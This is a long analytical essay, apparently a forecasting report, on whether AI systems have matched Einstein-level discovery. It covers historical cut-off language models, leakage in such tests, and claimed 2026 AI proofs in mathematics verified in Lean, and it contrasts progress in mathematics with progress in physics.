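| Hla's model, listed as GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
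| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the gap comes from questions that no one in 1900 could have answered. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, and found that removing such questions roughly halved the gap. But a model that gets most school science questions wrong could not be expected to invent quantum mechanics. Hla's result comes from a small model trained on little text, so it is almost no evidence about what a strong one could do.

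### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model can also fail to find a theory when it has plenty of data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a model far better observations than Isaac Newton had. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters. It was trained on the positions of planets and their suns in 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens, and learned to predict the next position.

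The predictions were superb. On solar systems that the model had not seen, they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. To find out whether Newton's law lay behind them, the group trained the model a little further, so that it would output the force on each planet. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's answers. By Newton's law the formula should be:

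force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) ÷ distance²

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance. To check the search method, the group repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and the search recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer had learned a set of local rules that worked for orbits but failed on anything else.

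The experiment matters for cut-off tests because it shows that accurate prediction is a poor sign of discovery. A judge has to ask for the law and then test that law on a different kind of problem. The experiment is much weaker evidence about AI in general, because the transformer was tiny, had read no physics or mathematics, and had not been asked to look for a simple law. Newton could also compare falling bodies, tides and the Moon. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa likewise limited the question to whether models have made the leap from prediction to understanding so far.

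Some evidence also suggests that the obstacle is the network's design. Vafa and colleagues cite a group that recovered Newton's law from orbital data in 2023 with a network modified for the purpose. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the transformer's failure in its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network favor some patterns over others. But if people must build in the right bias for each new law, they have done part of the discovery themselves.

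### Can a language model make Einstein's jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, who works for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, concludes that today's language models could not have invented general relativity and that making them larger would not help. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Logic leads from the axioms down to predictions, but no logical path leads from experience up to the axioms, so a scientist has to jump.

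Zahavy describes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to get the result. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases and their results. Abduction invents a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but argues that neither could have produced general relativity.

Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and there was hardly any. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Deduction can't supply axioms either, because it has to start from them.

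That leaves abduction, which Einstein did by imagining physical sensations. He imagined that a man falling from a roof would feel no weight, and guessed that gravity and acceleration might be the same thing. Zahavy argues that a language model has no sensations to draw on and only rearranges what others have written. He proposes giving AI a realistic simulated world in which it can act, so that it could cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

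The history is mostly right, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks discovery is just data compression. But Zahavy exaggerates the lack of an error signal. After 1905, Newton's gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, flatly contradicted special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. Zahavy grants that an AI could spot such contradictions by searching the literature, but replies that spotting the error is different from finding the fix.

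Other physicists did propose fixes. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity. He was trying to reconcile two published theories, and an AI could plausibly do the same. His theory was wrong, since even its improved version gave the wrong drift for Mercury's orbit. An AI that generated many such theories could have narrowed them down by checking each against that orbit, but nothing guarantees that curved space-time would have been among them.

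The argument is weakest where it moves from how Einstein found the principle to how anyone must find it. His account is good evidence of one route, but it can't show that a system without a body has no other, particularly as physics books are full of descriptions of falling, spinning and being pushed. Zahavy also cites the orbit experiment, but that model learned only from coordinates, not from such descriptions.

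More recent results count against Zahavy's argument but don't refute it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes his limit as still under debate, because laboratory experiments have confirmed predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. Proposing a hypothesis to explain a puzzling result is abduction, though on a smaller scale than relativity. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior researcher on the orbit experiment, called the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance that introduced new abstractions on a small scale, but added that the AI was still combining ideas from existing mathematics. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, however, and accepts that a different kind of simulation might work in mathematics.

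Zahavy's verdict that language models are "structurally incapable" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. A milder claim, that AI may take longer to find new principles in physics than new proofs in mathematics, is reasonable. Hassabis's test would not settle the dispute. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and the most important of these was already in print by 1911. A model could therefore pass the test without refuting most of his argument. Hla's prompt had the same flaw because it supplied the elevator thought experiment, which is the jump Zahavy says a model can't make.

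### How the test can mislead

Later text easily gets into old collections. A library may file a modern edition under the work's original publication date, or an old book may include a new introduction and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses from their scans. They note that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the words "Digitized by Google". An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

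Modern knowledge can also enter a model after its main training, when developers teach it to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern knowledge out by restricting answers to words from the historical source and a short list of common function words. Claude still wrote some of the questions, and people then checked those for leaks.

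Both groups looked for leaks by measuring how poorly the model predicts descriptions of events, in bits per byte of text. If no later text leaked into training, predictions should be worse for events after the model's cut-off, and on average they are. But an average over thousands of events can't rule out a single misdated physics textbook in the training text. For a test on relativity, someone would have to search that text for the theory itself and test the model on related facts, such as the eclipse of 1919.

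Even a perfectly clean collection would be small. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The old text is also lower in quality because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on the raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

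The shortage is worse for relativity than those totals suggest. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, but Einstein's papers and much of the literature he relied on were in German. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text. A serious attempt at Hassabis's test would need the German physics journals, with their equations intact.

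One way to test a strong model is to use discoveries published after its training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems from 30 papers, and all the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training cut-off. That suggests that earlier exposure inflates ordinary scores, although the later papers might have been harder. The method needs no old text, but it can't use Einstein's discoveries, because the model has already seen them. A model that finished training last spring can only be tested on discoveries from the past few months, and few of those will be comparable to relativity.

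Even careful testers can give away hints. The Einstein Test from May warns against guiding the system, yet one of its own examples is to ask a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. In 1905 time dilation was a surprising consequence of Einstein's theory, not a known puzzle, and nobody measured it until decades later. Asking for an explanation reveals that moving clocks slow down, which is most of the insight.

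Testers could count the hints a model needs instead of banning them. They could start with only the observations, add one clue at a time in an order fixed beforehand, and record how many clues the model has been given when it succeeds. If successive models needed six clues, then four, then one, forecasters would see a trend, whereas a pass-or-fail test would show no progress until a model passed.

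Judges who know the answer tend to read it into a model's vague suggestions. "Independent pulses" sounds nearly right to someone who has heard of photons, but a reader in 1900 would have had no reason to pick it out from the model's other suggestions. The remedy is to require numbers. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 seconds of arc, and the finished theory gives about 1.7. A model that answers 0.83 may only be repeating the 1911 paper, but one that reaches 1.7 from its own equations and also gets Mercury's orbit right has found something its training text did not contain.

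Testing a model on a known discovery also makes the task easier than the one Einstein faced. Everyone involved in the test knows that the problem can be solved in four years with the evidence available at the time. Einstein had no such assurance about general relativity or about the unified theory he failed to find. Because the testers pick the question, the model runs less risk of wasting its effort. They could restore some of that risk by giving it 50 questions that were open in physics in 1911, including several that stayed unsolved, and letting it choose which to pursue.

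### What a result would do to a date

How far a test result should move a forecast depends mainly on how likely a pass was beforehand. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that present methods, given enough computing, can produce work like Einstein's. The table shows how that belief should change after three different tests. The chances of a pass are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

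| Test | Chance of a pass if the methods can do it | Chance of a pass if they can't | Belief after a failure | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, small risk of a leak | 2% | 1% | 30% | 46% |
| Strong model, revealing hints | 80% | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| Strong model, clean text, no revealing hints | 60% | 2% | 15% | 93% |

For the failure in the last row, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.98), or about 15%. The models of 2026 belong in the first row, so their failures should barely change a forecast, and it is a mistake to cite Machina Mirabilis as proof that Einstein-level AI is far away. If a model that weak did pass, it would be sensible to check whether information about the discovery had leaked to it.

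A clean pass by a strong model would show that a machine can find a new principle when someone has chosen the problem. It would also count heavily against Zahavy if the cut-off came before 1907. Forecasters should then bring forward their dates for a new theory in physics, but they would still have to allow time for finding a worthwhile question and for experiments to confirm the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI could reproduce old theories but still found no new ones, the remaining obstacle might be physics itself.

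Waiting for a model to pass this test before expecting new discoveries would be unwise. The historical model that Levine and colleagues hope to build would match the best chatbot of late 2022, about four years behind the models that prove open conjectures today. Unless researchers learn to train strong models on much less text, AI trained on everything up to the present could make a discovery of Einstein's rank before any model trained only on text up to 1911 rediscovers his.

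## Judging new AI results in mathematics and physics

AI systems with access to today's knowledge have already made discoveries, so a forecaster should check whether single-field genius has arrived before predicting when it will. Mathematics is a good place to start because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an observation, such as an eclipse. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program accepts or rejects the whole proof. Five results from 2026 are the best evidence for genius.

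| Problem | The question | Who posed it | Who solved it in 2026 | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | How many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | Paul Erdős, 1946 | An OpenAI model, May | Experts read the proof |
| Navier–Stokes | Can a smoothly flowing fluid reach infinite speed? | Jean Leray, 1934; a prize problem since 2000 | An OpenAI model, September | Lean |
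| Local smoothing | How long can a wave stay sharply focused? | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | An OpenAI model, October | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | How evenly are the prime numbers spread? | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | An Anthropic mathematician with Claude, November | Lean and several independent checkers |
| VP versus VNP | Is the permanent of a grid of numbers far harder to compute than its determinant? | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Anthropic's AI, then OpenAI's, November | Lean |

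People chose all five questions, so only the answers can be credited to the AI systems. The five cases differ in how new the answers were and how much help the systems had.

### Points, fluids, waves and grids

On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four partners at distance one, or about two pairs per point. A finer grid gives more pairs. If the unit is five grid steps, a partner can be five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, which makes 12 partners, or about six pairs per point. Longer units give still more, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the number of pairs per point grows like a fixed power of n.

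The AI's solution borrowed tools from algebraic number theory that people had built. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, makes this point in remarks quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He also thinks that no human should get credit for the solution. Its new part was the connection between two fields, which is a real idea but not a new concept.

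The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Millennium Prize version of the question allows an outside force, such as the push of a propeller, as long as the force is also smooth, according to Quanta Magazine. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that blowup can happen. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

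Human mathematicians had come close by then. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, again with a smooth outside force. Terence Tao (2026), another Fields medalist, described their method, which extends one by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method adds ever smaller and faster ripples to a flow, and the larger ripples amplify the smaller ones until the smaller ones dominate. AI had contributed significantly to the proof, but Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks rewriting it.

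In November the same pair proved that a Navier–Stokes fluid can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that the pair used one of the expected approaches. They computed an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. They again relied heavily on AI, which let them complete an approach that specialists had already outlined.

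A wave spread over a wide area can come to a sharp focus, as sound does in a whispering gallery. The local smoothing conjecture states that the wave can't stay focused for long, so averaged over a short stretch of time, it must be smoother than at its worst instant. OpenAI's post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof on October 26. The model had found it eight days earlier, and a Lean version was ready a day after that. The proof matters mostly for its consequences. It settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the smallest space in which a needle can point in every direction, for every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case in 2025.

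The permanent and the determinant are both calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 20 by 20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only about 5,000 steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes tens of millions. Valiant conjectured that no method for the permanent can be fast, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. This is the claim that VP and VNP, two classes of formulas, are different. It is an algebraic relative of the more famous P versus NP problem, which is still open.

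Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the result on November 23, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in computational complexity "for now". The two companies finished so close together that neither AI was meaningfully ahead, but people working without AI had been stuck on the problem for 47 years.

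### Seventeen million lines of code

There are 455,052,511 prime numbers below ten billion. A standard formula, which estimates the count without finding individual primes, gives about 3,100 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at ten billion can't exceed about 92,000, and a similar limit holds however far one counts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the usual statement of the hypothesis, which is that all the zeros of a certain function that encodes the primes, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

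Anthropic described how an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. This first serious attempt failed, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can guarantee to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20 Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, that also covers the broader Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

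Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and supplied the starting point, an analogy with a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis by building a function that equals zero many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over at a point. Alpöge found one in a toy version of the problem and chose the setting in which to look for a general one. Claude then proposed imitating the one he had found with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and worked out most of the rest. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In Quanta Magazine's view, the result needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

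Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof within a day. They confirmed four things:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted this version, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
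3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one with a similar name. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers agreed, including some that outsiders wrote in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. A specialist had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in the argument, and Vakil updated the post to report them. This case suggests that machines are already more dependable than people at checking proofs.

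Not everything that AI companies publish gets this treatment. On October 6 OpenAI released more than 370 results, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that the papers fail to credit earlier ideas and contain errors serious enough for a retraction. The proof checked in Lean can also differ from the one people read. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem stands because Lean checked it, but readers of the written version may not be learning the argument that proves it.

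### Would a person who did this count as a genius?

If someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, almost everyone would rank that person among the greatest mathematicians. The simplest argument that AI has reached genius in a single field is to apply the same standard to it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The ages of the problems support this view. By a conservative estimate, Einstein was ten years ahead of everyone else on general relativity. An AI at least ten years ahead of unaided people would match that, and it is hard to believe that people were within ten years of solving all five problems.

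The obvious weakness in the comparison with Einstein is that no AI proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. Alpöge chose both the problem and the first line of attack. Einstein had help too, but Marcel Grossmann taught him existing geometry and did not give him the idea for general relativity. The results that seem to have needed the least human guidance, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, are less famous, so no single case combines the greatest result with the greatest independence. Still, the gap is narrowing, as OpenAI's model found the proof of local smoothing, a central problem in its field.

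Yates also compares the Riemann proof with Move 37 in Go. Buckmaster similarly called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss that comparison in *After Math* before asking whether mathematics could be "solved" as people say chess has been. These comparisons help the skeptics as much as the enthusiasts. Thomas Wolf complained that the rules of the game had set the question for Move 37, and a famous conjecture is also a question set in advance. Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed rules about which questions are worth asking, so a machine could solve every problem people set without addressing how to choose those questions.

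### Proofs that nobody understands

The most prominent objection came from 25 Fields medalists, whose declaration Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many areas, but they object that AI companies treat problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians solving a problem is only a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for having reached it.

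第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the reasoning in more detail. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign of wider progress, because people usually had to find a new method or concept first. Others then lectured on it, argued about it and simplified it until it was fit for a textbook. If a machine can find the answer without producing anything that people can use, the answer is no longer a sign of that progress. The medalists also warn that AI ideas won't come to life unless people develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

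A few days earlier, Tao had given the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Its value was in what mathematicians would learn by working on it. It was never important for its practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Tao (2026) feared that a solution generated mainly by AI would spoil the problem as a source of further advances, since the prize would be gone and mathematicians might never learn what the work would have taught them.

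The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Written out in ordinary mathematical language, it runs to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's four-page note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and he put the Riemann proof last. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) protested that nobody can claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it, which was true in November. It also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but that objection is no longer persuasive, given the checks.

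The best reply to the medalists came from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what mathematicians count as understanding has changed before. They came to accept symbols in place of drawings, and later proofs that relied on computers. The human-made classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to fully absorb. An AI's proof may take a whole community to interpret, and Nguyen doesn't see that as a defect.

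One encouraging example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Fable found in 2026. The conjecture, from 1939, was that if a function built from powers of several variables neither stretches nor shrinks volume anywhere, another function of the same kind can undo it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* reports that the construction was opaque at first, but mathematicians later supplied much of the understanding by working out why it succeeds, restating it in terms of geometry and generalizing it.

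The Riemann proof might take years to digest, though, because at 17 million lines it is far longer than a counterexample. Alpöge expects big simplifications soon, while Aaronson thinks extracting the ideas will take years. Mathematicians will probably remember the proof as a work of genius that was first written up very badly if its ideas turn out to be deep and widely useful, or as a calculation if it holds together only through an enormous number of unconnected tricks. Nobody could tell which in the first weeks, so the sensible position is that AI has shown it can settle questions at the highest level, but not yet that its proofs teach mathematicians as much as the best human ones did.

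In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, wants universities to give credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they do for a new proof. One could measure the second ability in an AI by asking it to explain the Riemann proof so that a graduate student sees why each main step was a natural thing to try. This doesn't look out of reach, since Alpöge, Buckmaster and their colleague Matei Coiculescu have written a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations with heavy help from AI.

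### Solving problems and building theories

Even a well-explained proof may not be the kind of work Einstein did. Some mathematicians answer questions, while others invent the concepts that later generations use to ask them. In the 1940s André Weil proposed several conjectures, including an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander Grothendieck spent years rebuilding geometry to try to prove them, and in 1974 Pierre Deligne used that work to prove the last and hardest one. Mathematicians in many fields now use Grothendieck's concepts every day. So far, none of the five results of 2026 has given mathematics new concepts of that kind.

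The definition of single-field genius doesn't require theory building. Erdős spent his life posing and solving problems and built no grand theory, yet he is one of the twentieth century's greatest mathematicians. It is fair to require theory building when comparing AI specifically with Einstein or Grothendieck, but unfair to add the requirement later because AI turned out to be good at solving problems.

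The Riemann proof may also contain a theory that nobody has extracted yet. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. A proof that draws on so much existing theory may have required some new connections.

*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November 2026 report in Quanta Magazine, gives the skeptics some evidence from the same branch of mathematics. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists look for solutions in fractions. Drawing lines through known solutions can produce others. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others this way, apart from a finite set of special ones. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how large ranks can be.

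In 2006 Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28, and the record rose by only one over the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, searches with AI raised it from 29 to 32. That is remarkably fast, but the searchers still used the technique Elkies had pioneered, and they did not settle whether ranks can grow without limit.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The race was for a record, so there was little reason to stop and build a theory, and people hadn't found a better technique in 20 years either. Failing on one open problem while others prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make an AI less impressive, just as Einstein's failure to unify physics doesn't diminish his work on relativity. The report does warn against treating a fast-rising number as a sign of new ideas, since three steps in four months on a measured scale came from doing more of the same.

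### Why physics has moved the other way

AI has achieved less in Einstein's own field. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, by Michael Shalyt and three colleagues, argues that the most visible contributions of AI have even been moving away from theory. Human physics went roughly through three stages:

- **Prediction.** Mayan astronomers forecast eclipses from cycles and had no law that explained them.
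- **Laws that fit data.** Kepler described the orbits of the planets with three equations but lacked the principle behind them.
- **Theories built on principles.** Newton and later Einstein started from a few principles and derived the equations.

AI went from the second stage back to the first. Early programs such as BACON searched for explicit equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well but give no equation that a physicist could examine.

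Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into three categories. Category A is a new solution or capability, such as a transistor or a weather forecast. Category B is a new equation or law, and category C is a new mathematical framework or principle, such as calculus or general relativity. They found AI examples in categories A and B, including a category B formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter in a region from how mass is distributed in nearby cosmic structures. Their table has only a question mark for AI discoveries in category C.

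They blame the difficulty of estimating which new ideas will be worth years of work, not a lack of creativity, and cite the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as evidence that AI can be creative. A program can generate any number of ideas, but it also has to judge which ones to pursue. Great physicists seem to have a feeling for this, but they rarely write it down, so a model has few examples to learn from. Training may even discourage this judgment. A language model learns to give answers that look sensible to most people in a field, whereas a revolutionary idea, like the one Einstein held on to for a decade, looks wrong to them until it succeeds.

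A prediction machine also lacks the assumptions that a theory has. When Newton's theory of gravity got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, physicists could ask which assumption was at fault. When a neural network makes a wrong forecast, its makers just retrain it. They have no assumption to give up, so the failure can't help establish a new principle the way Mercury's orbit helped confirm general relativity.

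The thesis describes which projects people have chosen to fund and celebrate more than what AI can do. Shalyt and colleagues say it is not a universal law and name exceptions, including language models that found explicit formulas for how particles scatter. Since they wrote in July 2026, the most impressive results have come from general-purpose models that produce step-by-step arguments, the opposite of a black box. The trend toward pure prediction was real, but it is a poor guide to the next few years.

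One part of their argument still holds after the autumn's proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms describe nature. In 1905 a perfect proof checker would have accepted every correct deduction from Newton's laws. A model trained against such a checker learns to reason from assumptions, whereas Einstein's achievement was to replace some of them. Shalyt and colleagues want a system that proposes temporary axioms, derives their consequences, and revises the axioms whenever they conflict with data or with each other. Until such a system works, forecasters should not assume that success with the Riemann hypothesis will carry over to gravity.

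### Is there another relativity to find?

Physics has had no revolution comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics for about a century, and physicists completed the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, in the 1970s. Perhaps AI has found no new principle because none is within reach. Shalyt and colleagues think it is too early to conclude this, but they take the possibility seriously.

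Some areas of science may have no simple laws to discover. Such laws tend to exist where events at different scales don't interfere. An astronomer, for example, can calculate the Moon's path without knowing anything about atoms. In many materials and in living cells, the scales can't be separated. There may be no short theory of how proteins fold, in which case AlphaFold's unexplained predictions are the best anyone will get.

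When AI finds no new laws of physics, either AI or physics could be to blame. One proposal for finding out which is to test AI on artificial worlds as well as on old discoveries. Programmers would invent a universe with hidden laws and ask an AI to find a simple theory of it. If the AI succeeded repeatedly in invented worlds but found nothing new in ours, the fault would probably lie with physics. Unlike old discoveries, the hidden laws could not have leaked into the training text. As in the historical tests, though, the programmers know that a simple answer exists, and they will tend to invent laws that resemble known ones.

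Forecasts can differ because some are about AI's ability and others are about what it will discover. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will have Einstein's ability in physics by 2040, and a 50% chance that a discovery as important as relativity can be made and tested by then. If the two are independent, the chance that AI makes such a discovery is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Two forecasters who give 80% and 40% may therefore agree about how capable AI will be.

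Two open problems in physics show how much the verdict on an AI result depends on the kind of question. The first is how to put the Standard Model on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time, so that computers can calculate with the whole theory. This works well for the force that holds atomic nuclei together but fails for the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that on an ordinary lattice, under reasonable assumptions, every left-handed particle comes with a right-handed counterpart. The second problem is quantum gravity, a theory that would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics.

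AI-assisted proposals for a lattice version of the Standard Model and for a theory of quantum gravity appeared in November 2026. The lattice version is partly a mathematical construction, so physicists can look for errors in it and run simulations. If it works, it will put known physics on a firmer footing without replacing any principle, which would make it a category B discovery or a very good category A one. A correct theory of quantum gravity would belong in category C beside Einstein's. But consistency alone can't show that a theory is correct, because more than one consistent theory might exist and at most one can describe nature. Both proposals are only a few weeks old and are still candidates, so it would be a mistake to change a forecast much because of them.

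### Waiting for experiments

Quantum gravity is an extreme example of how the need for experiments can delay a verdict on a new theory. Its effects should become strong at an energy about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator, can reach. Nobody can build a machine that reaches that energy. Physicists would have to look for faint traces in the early universe or in very delicate laboratory measurements, and some theories may predict no detectable traces.

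Less ambitious theories have also taken decades to confirm. Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle that bears his name in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first picked one up in 2015. A machine that produced either theory in an afternoon would hardly have shortened the wait, because physicists spent much of the time developing instruments.

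Experiments delay discovery as well as acceptance. Max Planck replaced the old formula for the radiation of hot bodies only because laboratories in Berlin had just measured that radiation more accurately than before. An AI that needs data nobody has collected can only wait or ask people to collect it. If a discovery takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiment, making the thinking a hundred times faster shortens the total from ten years to just over eight.

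That calculation is too pessimistic for some problems. As soon as Einstein finished general relativity, it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. Astronomers and particle physicists have since collected far more data than they have had time to study, and an AI could search it for puzzles. It could also pick out theories that existing equipment can test. Experiments on materials, for example, often take only weeks and don't need a collider. The first physics discovery by AI that everyone accepts will therefore probably explain an existing measurement or predict something that a small laboratory can check.

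### A lenient and a strict verdict

Whether a result counts as matching Einstein can depend heavily on the definition, as two of those set out earlier show. The lenient one requires an AI to solve a famous problem that people chose, and lets people suggest strategies. The strict one requires the AI to find both the question and the answer without direction, at least ten years before people would have done so without AI, and requires specialists to confirm and adopt the result.

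| Field | Lenient definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reached in 2026, arguably in May and clearly by November | Not reached: people chose the questions, and mathematicians have had little time to adopt the ideas |
| Physics | Not reached: AI has useful tools and formulas to its credit, but no confirmed answer to a famous open problem | Not reached: no AI has introduced a new principle that physicists accept |

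The lenient verdict for mathematics would stand without the Riemann hypothesis, because VP ≠ VNP and local smoothing would still qualify. Although the Navier–Stokes equations come from physics, the proof doesn't change the verdict there. It settles what the equations imply but adds nothing to what we know about how real water behaves.

In mathematics, the strict definition mainly requires an AI to choose a question that turns out to matter. Computers have proposed conjectures for decades. A program called Graffiti proposed them about networks of points and lines, and the Ramanujan Machine proposes formulas that involve numbers such as π. None of their conjectures has become a landmark like the Riemann hypothesis. A landmark takes time to recognize, so an AI may already have proposed one without anyone noticing. In physics, an AI could meet the lenient definition with a lattice theory that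 survives a year or two of scrutiny, while the strict definition requires a principle that experiments have confirmed. A forecaster who thinks AI will be able to find such a principle by 2030 could still reasonably give 2040 as the date when physicists will agree that it has.

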